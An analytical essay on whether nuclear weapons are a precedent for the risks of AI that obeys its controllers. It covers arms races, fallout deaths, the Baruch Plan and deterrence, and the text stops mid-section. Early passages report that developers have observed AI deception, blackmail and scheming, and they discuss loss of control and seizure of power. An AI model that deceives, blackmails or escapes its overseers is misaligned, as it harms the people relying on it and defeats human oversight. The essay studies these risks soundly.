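# Nuclear weapons as a precedent for the risks of obedient AI

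## What does it mean to use nuclear weapons as a precedent for obedient AI?

A nuclear weapon is a bomb or warhead that gets its explosive energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei and, in some designs, also from fusing light ones. The United States built the first in 1945 and that August dropped two on Japan, destroying much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No state has used one in war since, though nine now have them. Most analysts of nuclear risk think the main danger has been war and arms races between states, well ahead of terrorism and accidental explosions.

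Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often turn to the history of nuclear weapons because they expect AI to become powerful enough to decide wars or to kill on a comparable scale. Most of them want lessons about treaties, inspectors and safety rules. Some also reason that if the worst danger from nuclear weapons was conflict between the states that controlled them, the worst danger from AI that people control might be conflict between those who control it.

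### Why assume that AI obeys?

Obedient AI is AI that reliably does what its controllers intend, whatever their aims. It would serve a terrorist as reliably as it would serve a hospital. Much of the writing on AI catastrophe concerns systems that escape human control and act against human interests. Assuming that AI is obedient sets that possibility aside and leaves the question of which dangers would remain.

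In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses a thought experiment to examine the risks of powerful AI. He imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and considers what a national security adviser should fear. The newcomers might have hostile aims of their own. Even if they followed instructions, like mercenaries, terrorists could hire some of them to kill on a vast scale, and a dictator or company that controlled all of them could seize power. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, similarly thinks the basic danger is the power that artificial superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks people who find a rogue AI implausible have been wrong to dismiss the whole subject for that reason.

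The AI systems of 2026 do not meet the assumption of obedience. Amodei lists deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours developers have already seen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, rejects obedience as a basis for planning. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), two members of its governance team, regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence in the near term. They see no robust way to steer such systems and favour an internationally coordinated halt.

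### In what sense do nuclear weapons obey?

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and few states have the industrial facilities to produce it. Governments therefore own all the weapons. In the United States only the president can order their use, and the other nuclear states also reserve the decision for their top leadership. Military crews carry out the order. Many weapons also have coded locks, called permissive action links, that keep them from working until the crew enters a code from higher command.

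A technology can do exactly what people tell it to do and still cause a disaster that none of them wanted. A nuclear warhead has no aims, picks no targets and cannot refuse, so it is controllable in a narrow, mechanical sense. That control does not protect against a leader who misreads a radar warning, a crew that acts on its own or a safety switch that fails, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch.

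### Five channels, and two ways to rank them

A channel is one of the ways in which a technology leads to disaster. Five of them matter for the comparison with AI.

- State war takes two forms. In deliberate use, a state decides to attack on a correct understanding of the situation. In inadvertent war, a state launches because it wrongly believes that it is under attack.
- Arms racing is a build-up of weapons by rivals who respond to each other, each fearing to fall behind. The race kills few people directly, but it adds weapons to any war that follows.
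- Accident, for nuclear weapons, mainly means accidental detonation, in which a weapon explodes without any order from leaders because safeguards failed.
- Non-state use is use by a terrorist group, a criminal group or an individual.
- Seizure of power means that a small group gains lasting control over a state or the world.

Some cases are hard to classify under this scheme. Unauthorised use, in which people with physical access to a weapon fire it without a valid order, is probably closest to accident, since the leadership gave no order in either case. A false alarm that starts a war is harder to classify because an accident causes it but the result is a war. If two analysts agree on the facts but only one counts inadvertent war as an accident, that analyst will find a smaller lead for state war.

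A ranking also needs both frequency and severity. Expected deaths per year are the yearly chance that a channel produces a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. In an invented example, a terrorist attack with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 that would kill 100,000 people gives 1,000 expected deaths a year, while a war with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that would kill 100 million gives 100,000. The war is ten times less likely but causes a hundred times more expected deaths, so "main danger" can mean either channel unless the speaker specifies the measure. Expected deaths are a poor measure of the danger from a seizure of power, because much of its harm would be lost freedom.

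### The argument in steps

The inference from nuclear weapons to obedient AI runs as follows.

1. Nuclear weapons have done what their owners ordered.
2. The main danger from nuclear weapons has been conflict between states, through war and arms racing.
3. Obedient AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects that made state conflict the main danger.
4. Therefore state conflict will be the main danger from obedient AI.

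Few authors state it this directly. The closest to a worked example is Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (2024), a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Martin excludes catastrophes in which an AI clearly acts against its operators' decisions. He also assumes that AI advances over years, slowly enough for human organisations to remain the main actors. He starts from a 2019 survey in which researchers divided the risk of AI catastrophe among several scenarios. Going by the medians, they assigned about 40% of the probability to war, misuse and "other", although their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale of 7.

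Martin then wrote short stories about how such catastrophes might unfold and scored most of them out of 10 for plausibility and severity. Plausibility is how likely the story is. Severity is the chance that it would end in existential catastrophe, an irreversible loss of humanity's long-term potential, with 10 meaning certainty. Five of the stories cover the channels most relevant here.

| Martin's scenario | Channel | Plausibility | Severity |
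|---|---|---|---|
| "60 Second War": the United States and China fight over Taiwan with weapons that AI helped to develop | State war, deliberate | 4 | 9 |
| "Catalytic Conflict": a faulty Russian monitoring system raises a false alarm and NATO strikes first | State war, inadvertent | 5 | 7 |
| "21st Century Visigoths": small groups acquire cheap and highly destructive weapons | Non-state use | 5 | 8 |
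| "2084": China turns a lead in AI into world conquest | Seizure of power | 2 | 6 |
| "Authoritarian Pivotal Act": a company uses a superintelligence that it controls to take over | Seizure of power | 3 | 4 |

Martin concludes that war is the biggest threat overall, but the scores do not support this. The terrorism scenario scores the same as the false-alarm war on plausibility and higher on severity. It scores one point lower than the Taiwan war on severity but higher on plausibility. Multiplying the two scores, a crude step that Martin does not take, would put terrorism first with 40, against 36 and 35 for the wars. Martin concedes that mass terror may be comparable to war and says that the scores reflect "initial intuition and judgement", so the case for putting war first has to rest on his reasons.

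Martin's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2024) gives two arguments. One is from precedent, since new technologies have often proved destructive through war. This argument has the broader base of the two because it draws on the whole history of military technology. Martin uses past wars to set a lower bound on the probability of a future one, which can't be done for a stable world dictatorship or a terrorist attack that kills hundreds of millions, because there has never been one of either.

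The other reason is that several AI-enabled weapons look feasible soon, above all biological weapons and cyberweapons. This supports a focus on war less than it seems to, because Martin notes that states have generally shown little interest in biological weapons, given their tactical limits, and he finds their use by rogue actors alarming. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that such weapons, unlike nuclear ones, may be cheap to develop and hard to regulate, which would suit a terrorist group. Martin answers that governments can put far more resources into surveillance and defence than small groups can put into attack, and that few people want to exterminate humanity. His answer depends on how far the advantage shifts from defence to offence, which he regards as unsettled.

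Martin also relies on precedent when he gives seizure of power a low rating. Totalitarian states have been rare, he reasons, so a global one is unlikely without some change that favours it. Amodei thinks obedient AI is such a change. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane people will be. Machines that follow instructions would remove that check, so Amodei worries more about seizure of power than about destruction by small groups. If he is right, the rarity of totalitarian states is weak evidence about the future, because human disobedience helped keep them rare.

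### How much similarity does a precedent need?

Martin's use of history is unusual in a literature that mostly concerns governance. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear case for lessons about AI, and sorted them into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology, including the failed American proposal of 1946, the Baruch Plan, to put atomic energy under international control;
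- international security and strategy, where authors borrow ideas such as deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements, where the usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- domestic safety regulation, where the models are the rules and liability laws for nuclear power.

According to Hatz, critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, while a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device. They add that software is hard to detect, that private actors do much of the research, that experts disagree about the risks, and that the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero make several of these points in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). They grant that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs, fissile material for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI, but they consider the differences more significant. By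 their count, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. The nuclear case provides concepts for thinking about strategic rivalry and warnings about policies that failed. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once took comparable ones seriously. The differences can also be instructive, as when a scholar works out why inspections that suit uranium would not suit software.

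This is a good defence of most of the 43 works, but not of the numbered argument. That argument predicts which channel will do the most harm, and the prediction fails if the causes behind the nuclear ranking are absent for AI. Borrowing a concept such as deterrence is different because it doesn't require believing that deterrence will work for AI. Hatz also repeats a caution from earlier authors, especially relevant to forecasts, that there has been only one nuclear age and history does not show how it would have gone otherwise.

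MIRI's objection is more radical. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists ten ways in which superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Some of these differences disappear if AI is obedient. Like a bomb, obedient AI would by definition make no plans of its own and remain the property of the state that built it. Other differences remain, even if MIRI is far too pessimistic about control. Nuclear weapons do not replicate or improve themselves. Private investors are not paying to multiply the world's stockpile tenfold every year. Building one bomb does not let its maker deploy 100,000 copies a week later, and world leaders know that a nuclear war could kill them and their families.

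Barnett and Scher's ratings of the risks in four possible futures raise a related difficulty. Even if loss of control is left out, the order of the other dangers depends on who runs the technology. If the US government races to dominate AI, they rate war and authoritarian lock-in as high risks and misuse by malicious or careless actors as low. If private firms carry on under light regulation, they rate misuse as high and war as medium. These ratings are judgements, like Martin's, but they suggest that obedience alone may not determine any ranking of the dangers.

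### What the evidence has to test

The least contested premise is that nuclear weapons did what their owners ordered, though accidents and near-detonations could weaken it. The claim that conflict between states was the main danger is familiar, but it is harder to establish than it seems. States have used only two nuclear weapons in war, so the claim is mostly about wars that did not happen. It depends on how close those wars came to happening, how many people they would have killed, and why no terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon.

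The most doubtful part of the precedent is the claim that obedient AI resembles nuclear weapons. Only states have owned nuclear weapons, so there is no case of a terrorist, a company or a lone individual controlling one. State conflict may have come first because the weapons were obedient, or because only governments could get the fissile material, and the nuclear record alone can't show which. Comparisons with chemical, biological and cyber weapons can help, since people direct those too and some are much easier to obtain. The resemblance also depends on two features of AI. Others can copy its capabilities, and it does economic work, which gives its owners a reason to use it every day instead of holding it in reserve.

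## Who has been harmed by nuclear weapons, and in what way?

The nuclear bombs that the United States dropped on Japan killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in 1945. Radioactive debris from test explosions has probably killed several hundred thousand more people around the world over the decades since. Making the weapons also caused illness, for which tens of thousands of American miners and factory workers have received compensation.

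### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land, radiation specialists at the US National Cancer Institute, write in American Scientist (2006) that heat and blast from both bombs caused most of the injuries within 5 kilometres. Direct radiation was a major factor only within 3 kilometres, and little radioactive debris came down afterwards because the bombs exploded high above the ground.

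Most authors give one of two death tolls for the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The historian Alex Wellerstein traced the source of each in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2020). The lower toll, about 70,000 dead in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki, comes from US government and military investigators in the 1940s. The higher toll, about 140,000 and 70,000, comes from a new estimate by Japanese and international scientists in 1977.

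Estimates of the death toll in Hiroshima and Nagasaki differ mainly because nobody knows how many people were in the two cities. The American investigators worked out what share of people had died at each distance from the explosion, partly from school records. To get a death toll, they had to multiply these shares by the population, but the official population figures missed many people. A group that re-estimated the toll in 1977 added Korean forced labourers, commuters and others whom the first count had left out. Stafford Warren, who led the American effort, told Congress that he had no figures he could call "more than a guess".

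Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the low and high estimates. He notices that writers who defend the bombings tend to use the low figures, while those who stress the suffering tend to use the high ones. For Hiroshima, at least, the low figure looks too low. Warbird Forum, a personal website on military history, reports that a survey by the city collected the names of 88,800 people who were there in early August 1945 and died before the end of the year. If that is right, the true number is probably higher, because a list of names will miss families who died together.

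Nearly all the estimates count only deaths within months of the bombings, so they leave out survivors who later died of cancer. The dispute over the death toll matters little for comparing the ways nuclear weapons have harmed people, because by either count a state's deliberate use of them killed more than 100,000 people within a few months.

### Fallout from test explosions

States went on exploding nuclear weapons after the war to test them. *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen and Østern, 2025), a study for the humanitarian organisation Norwegian People's Aid, counts 2,069 tests between 1945 and 2017, involving 2,425 devices. The United States carried out 1,054 of the tests, the Soviet Union 715 and France 210. The study's total is higher than the usual 2,056 because it includes twelve British safety tests in Australia and a suspected Israeli explosion in 1979.

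About a quarter of the tests, 541, took place in the atmosphere, in space or in the sea, and these did most of the damage to health. An explosion near the ground vaporises soil and carries it upwards. The heavier particles come down within a few hundred kilometres as fallout, while the lightest can stay in the upper atmosphere for years and settle all over the world. People receive radiation from particles on the ground and from food. In the United States, people took in one harmful product, iodine-131, mainly through milk. Cows ate contaminated grass, and the iodine passed into their milk and collected in the thyroids of the people who drank it.

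The highest doses came from a single American test, Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The explosion was larger than expected, and the wind carried the cloud over inhabited islands instead of open sea. Fallout reached 82 people from Rongelap, 167 on Utrik, 28 American weathermen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Simon and colleagues estimate in *American Scientist* that the thyroid of a one-year-old on Rongelap received more than 100 grays, about 5,000 times the dose from a whole-body CT scan. Bravo was detonated on orders rather than by accident, and these exposures count as harm from testing whether or not anyone intended them.

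Most people alive at the time received tiny doses, and the worldwide death toll depends on how harmful those doses were. The figure that Casey-Maslen and Østern use goes back to a 1991 study by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) and the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), which used a three-step method.

1. Add up the radiation doses of everyone on Earth. United Nations scientists had put the sum at 5.44 million person-sieverts by the year 2000 and 30.44 million in the long run. A sievert is a unit of dose that takes account of biological harm, and a thousand people who receive a thousandth of a sievert each make one person-sievert.
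2. Take the risk of fatal cancer per sievert from a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. Such risk estimates have come mostly from studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
3. Multiply the two.

One study estimated that fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests would cause 430,000 extra cancer deaths by 2000, with a range of 320,000 to 650,000, and 2.4 million eventually. A later international study estimated 1.5 million over the next 10,000 years. Casey-Maslen and Østern estimate at least two million over time, and expect a similar number of deaths from heart disease and stroke.

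Both organisations behind the 1991 figure have campaigned on nuclear issues, but their inputs came from official scientific bodies. The weaker point is the assumption that risk stays proportional to dose, however small the dose. Some official bodies divide the risk at low doses by 1.5 or 2. Casey-Maslen and Østern reject that correction, citing a study of 310,000 nuclear workers in which the risk per unit of dose was, if anything, higher at low doses. The choice changes the estimate, but not by orders of magnitude. The National Academy's 2006 risk estimate, about one cancer death for every 20,000 people who receive a thousandth of a sievert, would give roughly 270,000 deaths by 2000 from the same doses.

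The long-run total of two million deaths is much less certain. Carbon-14, which takes 5,730 years to lose half its radioactivity, delivers 85% of the eventual dose. Most of those deaths therefore lie in the future, some of them thousands of years away, and will happen only if cancer remains as deadly as it is now.

No one can check such totals by counting victims, because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other cancer. There are two kinds of estimate for the United States, though, and their results differ widely.

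The first kind of estimate again multiplies dose by risk. Two federal health agencies estimated that all countries' nuclear tests caused about 11,000 extra deaths among Americans. The National Research Council's *Exposure of the American Population to Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2003), a review of the agencies' draft, attributes most of these deaths to thyroid cancer. That is hard to believe, since few people die of thyroid cancer. IEER estimates about 2,500 thyroid cancer deaths, assuming that 5% of some 50,000 cases were fatal. It attributes the 11,000 deaths to radiation from outside the body and estimates about 17,000 deaths in all.

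The second kind looks for the deaths in mortality records. Keith Meyers's *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (2021) compares US counties that received a lot of fallout from the Nevada tests of 1951 to 1958 with counties that received little, and finds that death rates rose more in the first group. Depending on the statistical model, it estimates between 90,700 and 359,600 extra deaths from all causes, including between 21,100 and 80,900 from cancer. Deaths in car accidents, which fallout could not have caused, showed no such pattern.

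Meyers's approach catches causes of death that cancer models leave out, but the results vary considerably with the method. An earlier draft gave 340,000 to 690,000 deaths, according to *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* (Quartz, 2017). He also has to assume that most people died in the county where the fallout reached them. His highest figure is hard to reconcile with the 1991 study's worldwide estimate. The Nevada tests he studied had a combined force of about one megaton, against 440 for all atmospheric tests, yet by that figure they killed almost as many people in the United States as the 1991 study estimated for the whole world by 2000. Fresh fallout close to farms does more harm per kiloton, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it, so the top of his range is more doubtful than the bottom.

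### Miners and weapons workers

The best records of harm to the people who mined the uranium and built the bombs come from compensation schemes. These schemes count approved claims for illness, so their totals are not death tolls.

A 1990 US law pays people who developed certain diseases after mining uranium, taking part in an atmospheric test or living downwind of one. Since 2025 it has also covered people who lived near some radioactive waste sites. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)*, reports 51,994 approved claims by August 2026, worth about $3.4 billion. Downwind residents made 31,175 of them, uranium workers 9,812, test participants 5,837 and people who lived near waste sites 5,170.

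Applicants must show that they worked or lived in an eligible place during an eligible period and that they have a listed disease. They do not have to prove that radiation caused it. The total therefore includes some people who would have fallen ill anyway, and leaves out people who lived just outside an eligible county. The total also depends heavily on politics. The scheme closed to new claimants in June 2024, and Congress revived and widened it a year later. According to the Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 08/28/2026* (2026), 51,709 new claims for decades-old harm had arrived under the new rules by late August 2026.

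A second American program compensates workers from the nuclear weapons plants. *The Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act (EEOICPA)* (Szymendera, 2021) lists radiation, beryllium and silica among the exposures that may have made them ill. More than 61,000 workers had received over $6 billion by August 2010 (Insurance Journal, 2010), and payments had passed $27 billion by May 2026, according to PolicyRisk's online guide to the law, *EEOICPA* (2026). Uranium workers can collect under both laws, so adding the two groups would count some people twice.

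Records elsewhere are less complete. France has recognised only 1,026 victims of its tests, according to IPPNW (2026). Casey-Maslen and Østern point out that two of them are Algerian, although France tested weapons in Algeria both above and below ground. They blame the paperwork, the language barrier and the standard of evidence. A low number of recognised victims may just mean that a scheme is hard to use.

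### The toll by channel

Accidents involving nuclear weapons have probably killed hundreds of people, mostly crew members who died when aircraft crashed or submarines sank with weapons aboard. None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon, and no group has used one to seize power.

| Channel | Harm so far | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
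| State war, August 1945 | Deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki within months | 110,000 to 210,000 | Wellerstein |
| State war since then | Deaths from nuclear attack | 0 | Congressional Research Service |
| Arms racing: testing | Cancer deaths worldwide by 2000 | 320,000 to 650,000 | Casey-Maslen and Østern |
| Arms racing: testing | Cancer deaths worldwide, eventual total | 1.5 to 2.4 million | Casey-Maslen and Østern |
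| Arms racing: testing | Deaths in the United States (overlaps with the worldwide figures) | 11,000 to 359,600 | National Research Council; Meyers |
| Arms racing: production | US uranium workers with approved claims, to 2026 | 9,812 | Congressional Research Service |
| Arms racing: production | US weapons workers with paid claims, to 2010 | More than 61,000 | Insurance Journal |
| Accident | Deaths from accidental detonation | 0 | No known case |
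| Accident | Deaths in crashes, fires and sinkings | Probably hundreds | Rough figure from known losses |
| Non-state use | Deaths from a terrorist nuclear explosion | 0 | No known case |
| Seizure of power | Deaths | 0 | No known case |

The nuclear arms race killed people without a war, and it may have killed more than the two bombs dropped on Japan. The deaths from 1945 are more certain because there were bodies and names to record, while deaths from fallout have to be calculated. Even by the low estimates, testing is by far the deadliest thing anyone has done with nuclear weapons since Nagasaki.

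Rivalry between states helped cause this. American officials had shelved the idea of a mainland test site unless a national emergency arose. As Meyers recounts, the first Soviet test in 1949 pushed the Truman administration to speed up its weapons programme, and the Korean War provided that emergency. A flyer circulated around the Nevada site in January 1951 assured residents that the tests would pose no danger outside the range.

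Nuclear weapons have mostly harmed bystanders and the citizens of the states that detonated them, and seldom those states' enemies. Test workers and people who lived near the test sites, many of them on colonised or Indigenous land, received the largest individual doses of radiation. But most of the estimated deaths are among the billions of people who lived far from any test and received very little radiation each. States caused this harm with weapons that detonated on command.

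The deaths from the 1945 bombings and the testing that followed therefore support ranking states first among the dangers, though only states have had nuclear weapons. The attacks and tests that caused these deaths have largely stopped. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up atmospheric testing in 1963, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980.

The ranking of future dangers depends mostly on whether another nuclear war or a terrorist nuclear bomb is the greater risk. Neither nuclear war nor nuclear terrorism has killed anyone since August 1945, so we cannot compare the two risks by counting deaths since then.

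## Why did rival states race for nuclear weapons, and why did the race not end in war?

At the end of 1945 the United States had two atomic bombs and no other state had any. Forty years later the nuclear states had more than 70,000 weapons, almost all American or Soviet, and neither superpower had fired one at the other. To judge how dangerous conflict between nuclear states has been, we need to know why they built so many weapons and why no war followed.

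| Date | Nuclear weapons in the world |
|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | About 170 American; first Soviet test in August |
| Mid-1980s | More than 70,000 |
| January 2026 | 12,187 |

The figures for the 1940s come from declassified US government records. The peak figure comes from L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The latest total is an estimate by Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for military use, about 9,745, is rising. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), it rose in 2025 for the ninth year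 running.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make a rival less safe, so the rival arms in turn. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. The dilemma can be modeled as a simple game in which the United States and the Soviet Union each choose whether to build weapons or hold back, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is the American ranking and the second is the Soviet one.

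| | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

1. If the Soviet Union holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building, because it would then have a monopoly.
2. If the Soviet Union builds, the United States gets 1 by holding back, because it would be at its rival's mercy, and 2 by building.
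3. The United States therefore does better by building whatever the Soviet Union does, and the same is true the other way round.
4. Both build and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had built.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own.

The table assumes that each state most wants a monopoly. The political scientist Graham Allison, in *The National Insecurity of AI*, thinks this was true of both superpowers, and that each one's second choice was a world in which only the two of them had the bomb. But states with no wish to dominate can also end up racing. Suppose each prefers mutual restraint to a monopoly, which swaps the 3s and 4s in the table. Holding back is now the best choice for a state that trusts its rival to do the same.

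How much a state must trust its rival before it holds back depends on the stakes. Suppose it values the outcome at 4 if neither state builds, 3 if only it builds, 2 if both build, and 1 if only the rival builds. If *p* is the chance that the rival builds, holding back is worth 4 − 3*p* on average and building is worth 3 − *p*, so building is better once *p* is above one half. If being the only unarmed state would be a catastrophe, worth −10 instead of 1, holding back is worth only 4 − 14*p*, and building is better once *p* is above about 8%. A government that fears conquest will therefore build even when it thinks its rival probably won't.

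This makes the race sensitive to bad intelligence. In late 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap". By September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which meant that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

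Fear of the rival was only one reason states built nuclear weapons. The American stockpile reached about 31,000 warheads in 1967, far more than the country could have needed for retaliation, partly because the army, navy and air force each wanted its own nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda list several causes of today's programmes, including ageing equipment, corporate lobbying and media hype. They think the most important is probably each state's wish to be sure it could still retaliate after an attack.

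### The Baruch Plan

The United States had a chance to prevent the race before the Soviet Union had a bomb. As Allison recounts, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, advised President Truman in 1945 to share the American monopoly with the Soviet Union and Britain, which would supervise a global nuclear order together. The government proposed international ownership instead.

In early 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, worked out a plan for international control of nuclear technology. It concluded that inspections would not be enough, because a plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Anyone who then found a national enrichment plant would know that its government was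 cheating, without having to prove what the plant was for.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added that violators must face swift punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

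Each plan would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and a United Nations majority friendly to Washington could have punished it. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, with no way to check what was happening inside a closed country. Both governments might have preferred a world without the bomb to an arms race, but every way of getting there included a stage in which one of them risked the worst outcome in the table.

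The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and it went no further.

Historians disagree about whether either side's offer was sincere. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, and Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. He would probably have refused any plan that let foreigners inspect Soviet industry, so milder terms probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan.

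### Why did the American monopoly not bring domination?

For four years the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons. It did not conquer the Soviet Union, and it failed to prevent a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, both in 1948.

One reason the race did not end in war is that the United States, while it was the only nuclear power, had very little to threaten the Soviet Union with. In mid-1948 it had 50 bombs, none of them assembled. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and only about 30 bombers could carry one. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the air force's plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

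Some Americans wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. In January 1946 Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The idea became more popular after the Soviet test, when time seemed to be running out. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called publicly for a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned the speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb plants in a week. NSC-68, the secret strategy paper of April 1950, had already rejected preventive war. It argued that a surprise attack would probably not force a surrender and that many Americans would find it morally repugnant.

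The US government also expected the first Soviet bomb later than it came. In mid-1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Intelligence errors can understate a threat, although in the case of the missile gap they exaggerated it.

The American nuclear monopoly is weak evidence that a state with a decisive weapon will not use it to dominate others, because the weapon was not yet decisive and the United States was a democracy that had just sent most of its army home.

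### Do nuclear weapons help states to coerce?

Two bodies of research on later crises seem to contradict each other. *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, argues that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for extracting concessions. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied just over 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another give something up or face force. Threats by nuclear states worked about a fifth of the time, and threats by other states about a third. They argue that few governments believe anyone would launch a nuclear attack over a limited demand, because it would be a bad way to seize territory and would bring widespread condemnation.

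Matthew Kroenig, in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), argues that nuclear superiority matters. He examined 20 crises between nuclear states and found that the state with the larger arsenal was much more likely to achieve its aims. He describes such a crisis as a contest in taking risks. Both sides would suffer terribly in a nuclear war, but the side that would suffer less can take greater risks.

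The results are easier to reconcile than the two camps suggest, because the studies make different comparisons. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have the bomb with states that do not, and count only demands for change. Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, and can count a state as a winner if it keeps what it has. An arsenal could help its owner resist demands without making the owner's own demands more likely to succeed.

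Both studies also have trouble establishing cause and effect. Governments seldom threaten openly when the target would give way quietly, so the recorded threats may be mostly cases where the target was unlikely to yield. Kroenig's 20 crises repeatedly involve the same few states, and the state with more warheads often also had the stronger navy or more at stake. His mechanism is also doubtful when warhead numbers are high, since a leader who expects to lose every large city may not care that the enemy would lose slightly more.

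The political scientist John Mueller goes further than Sechser and Fuhrmann, listing cases in which the bomb failed even to deter, in a chapter on nuclear alarmism for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Arab states attacked Israel in 1973 although it presumably had nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. Iraq would not leave Kuwait in 1990 even though the coalition opposing it had tens of thousands of warheads. On balance, the evidence gives little support to the fear that a nuclear state can rule its neighbours by threatening them.

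### Deterrence and the danger of vulnerable weapons

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. It works only if the attacker believes that the victim could still retaliate after a surprise attack and would choose to. The ability to retaliate after such an attack is called a secure second strike. In the 1950s, American bombers were based at a limited number of airfields, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that a surprise attack might destroy most of them on the ground.

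Weapons that an enemy can destroy before they are launched make a crisis more dangerous, because whoever strikes first gains an advantage. Suppose that two states each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and that an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. The attacker would then need 200 warheads to be sure of destroying all of the other side's silos.

- If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys only 50 enemy missiles. The attacker then has none left and the victim has 50.
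- If every missile carries ten warheads that can hit separate targets, 20 missiles are enough to destroy all 100 of the enemy's. The attacker still has 80 missiles with 800 warheads.

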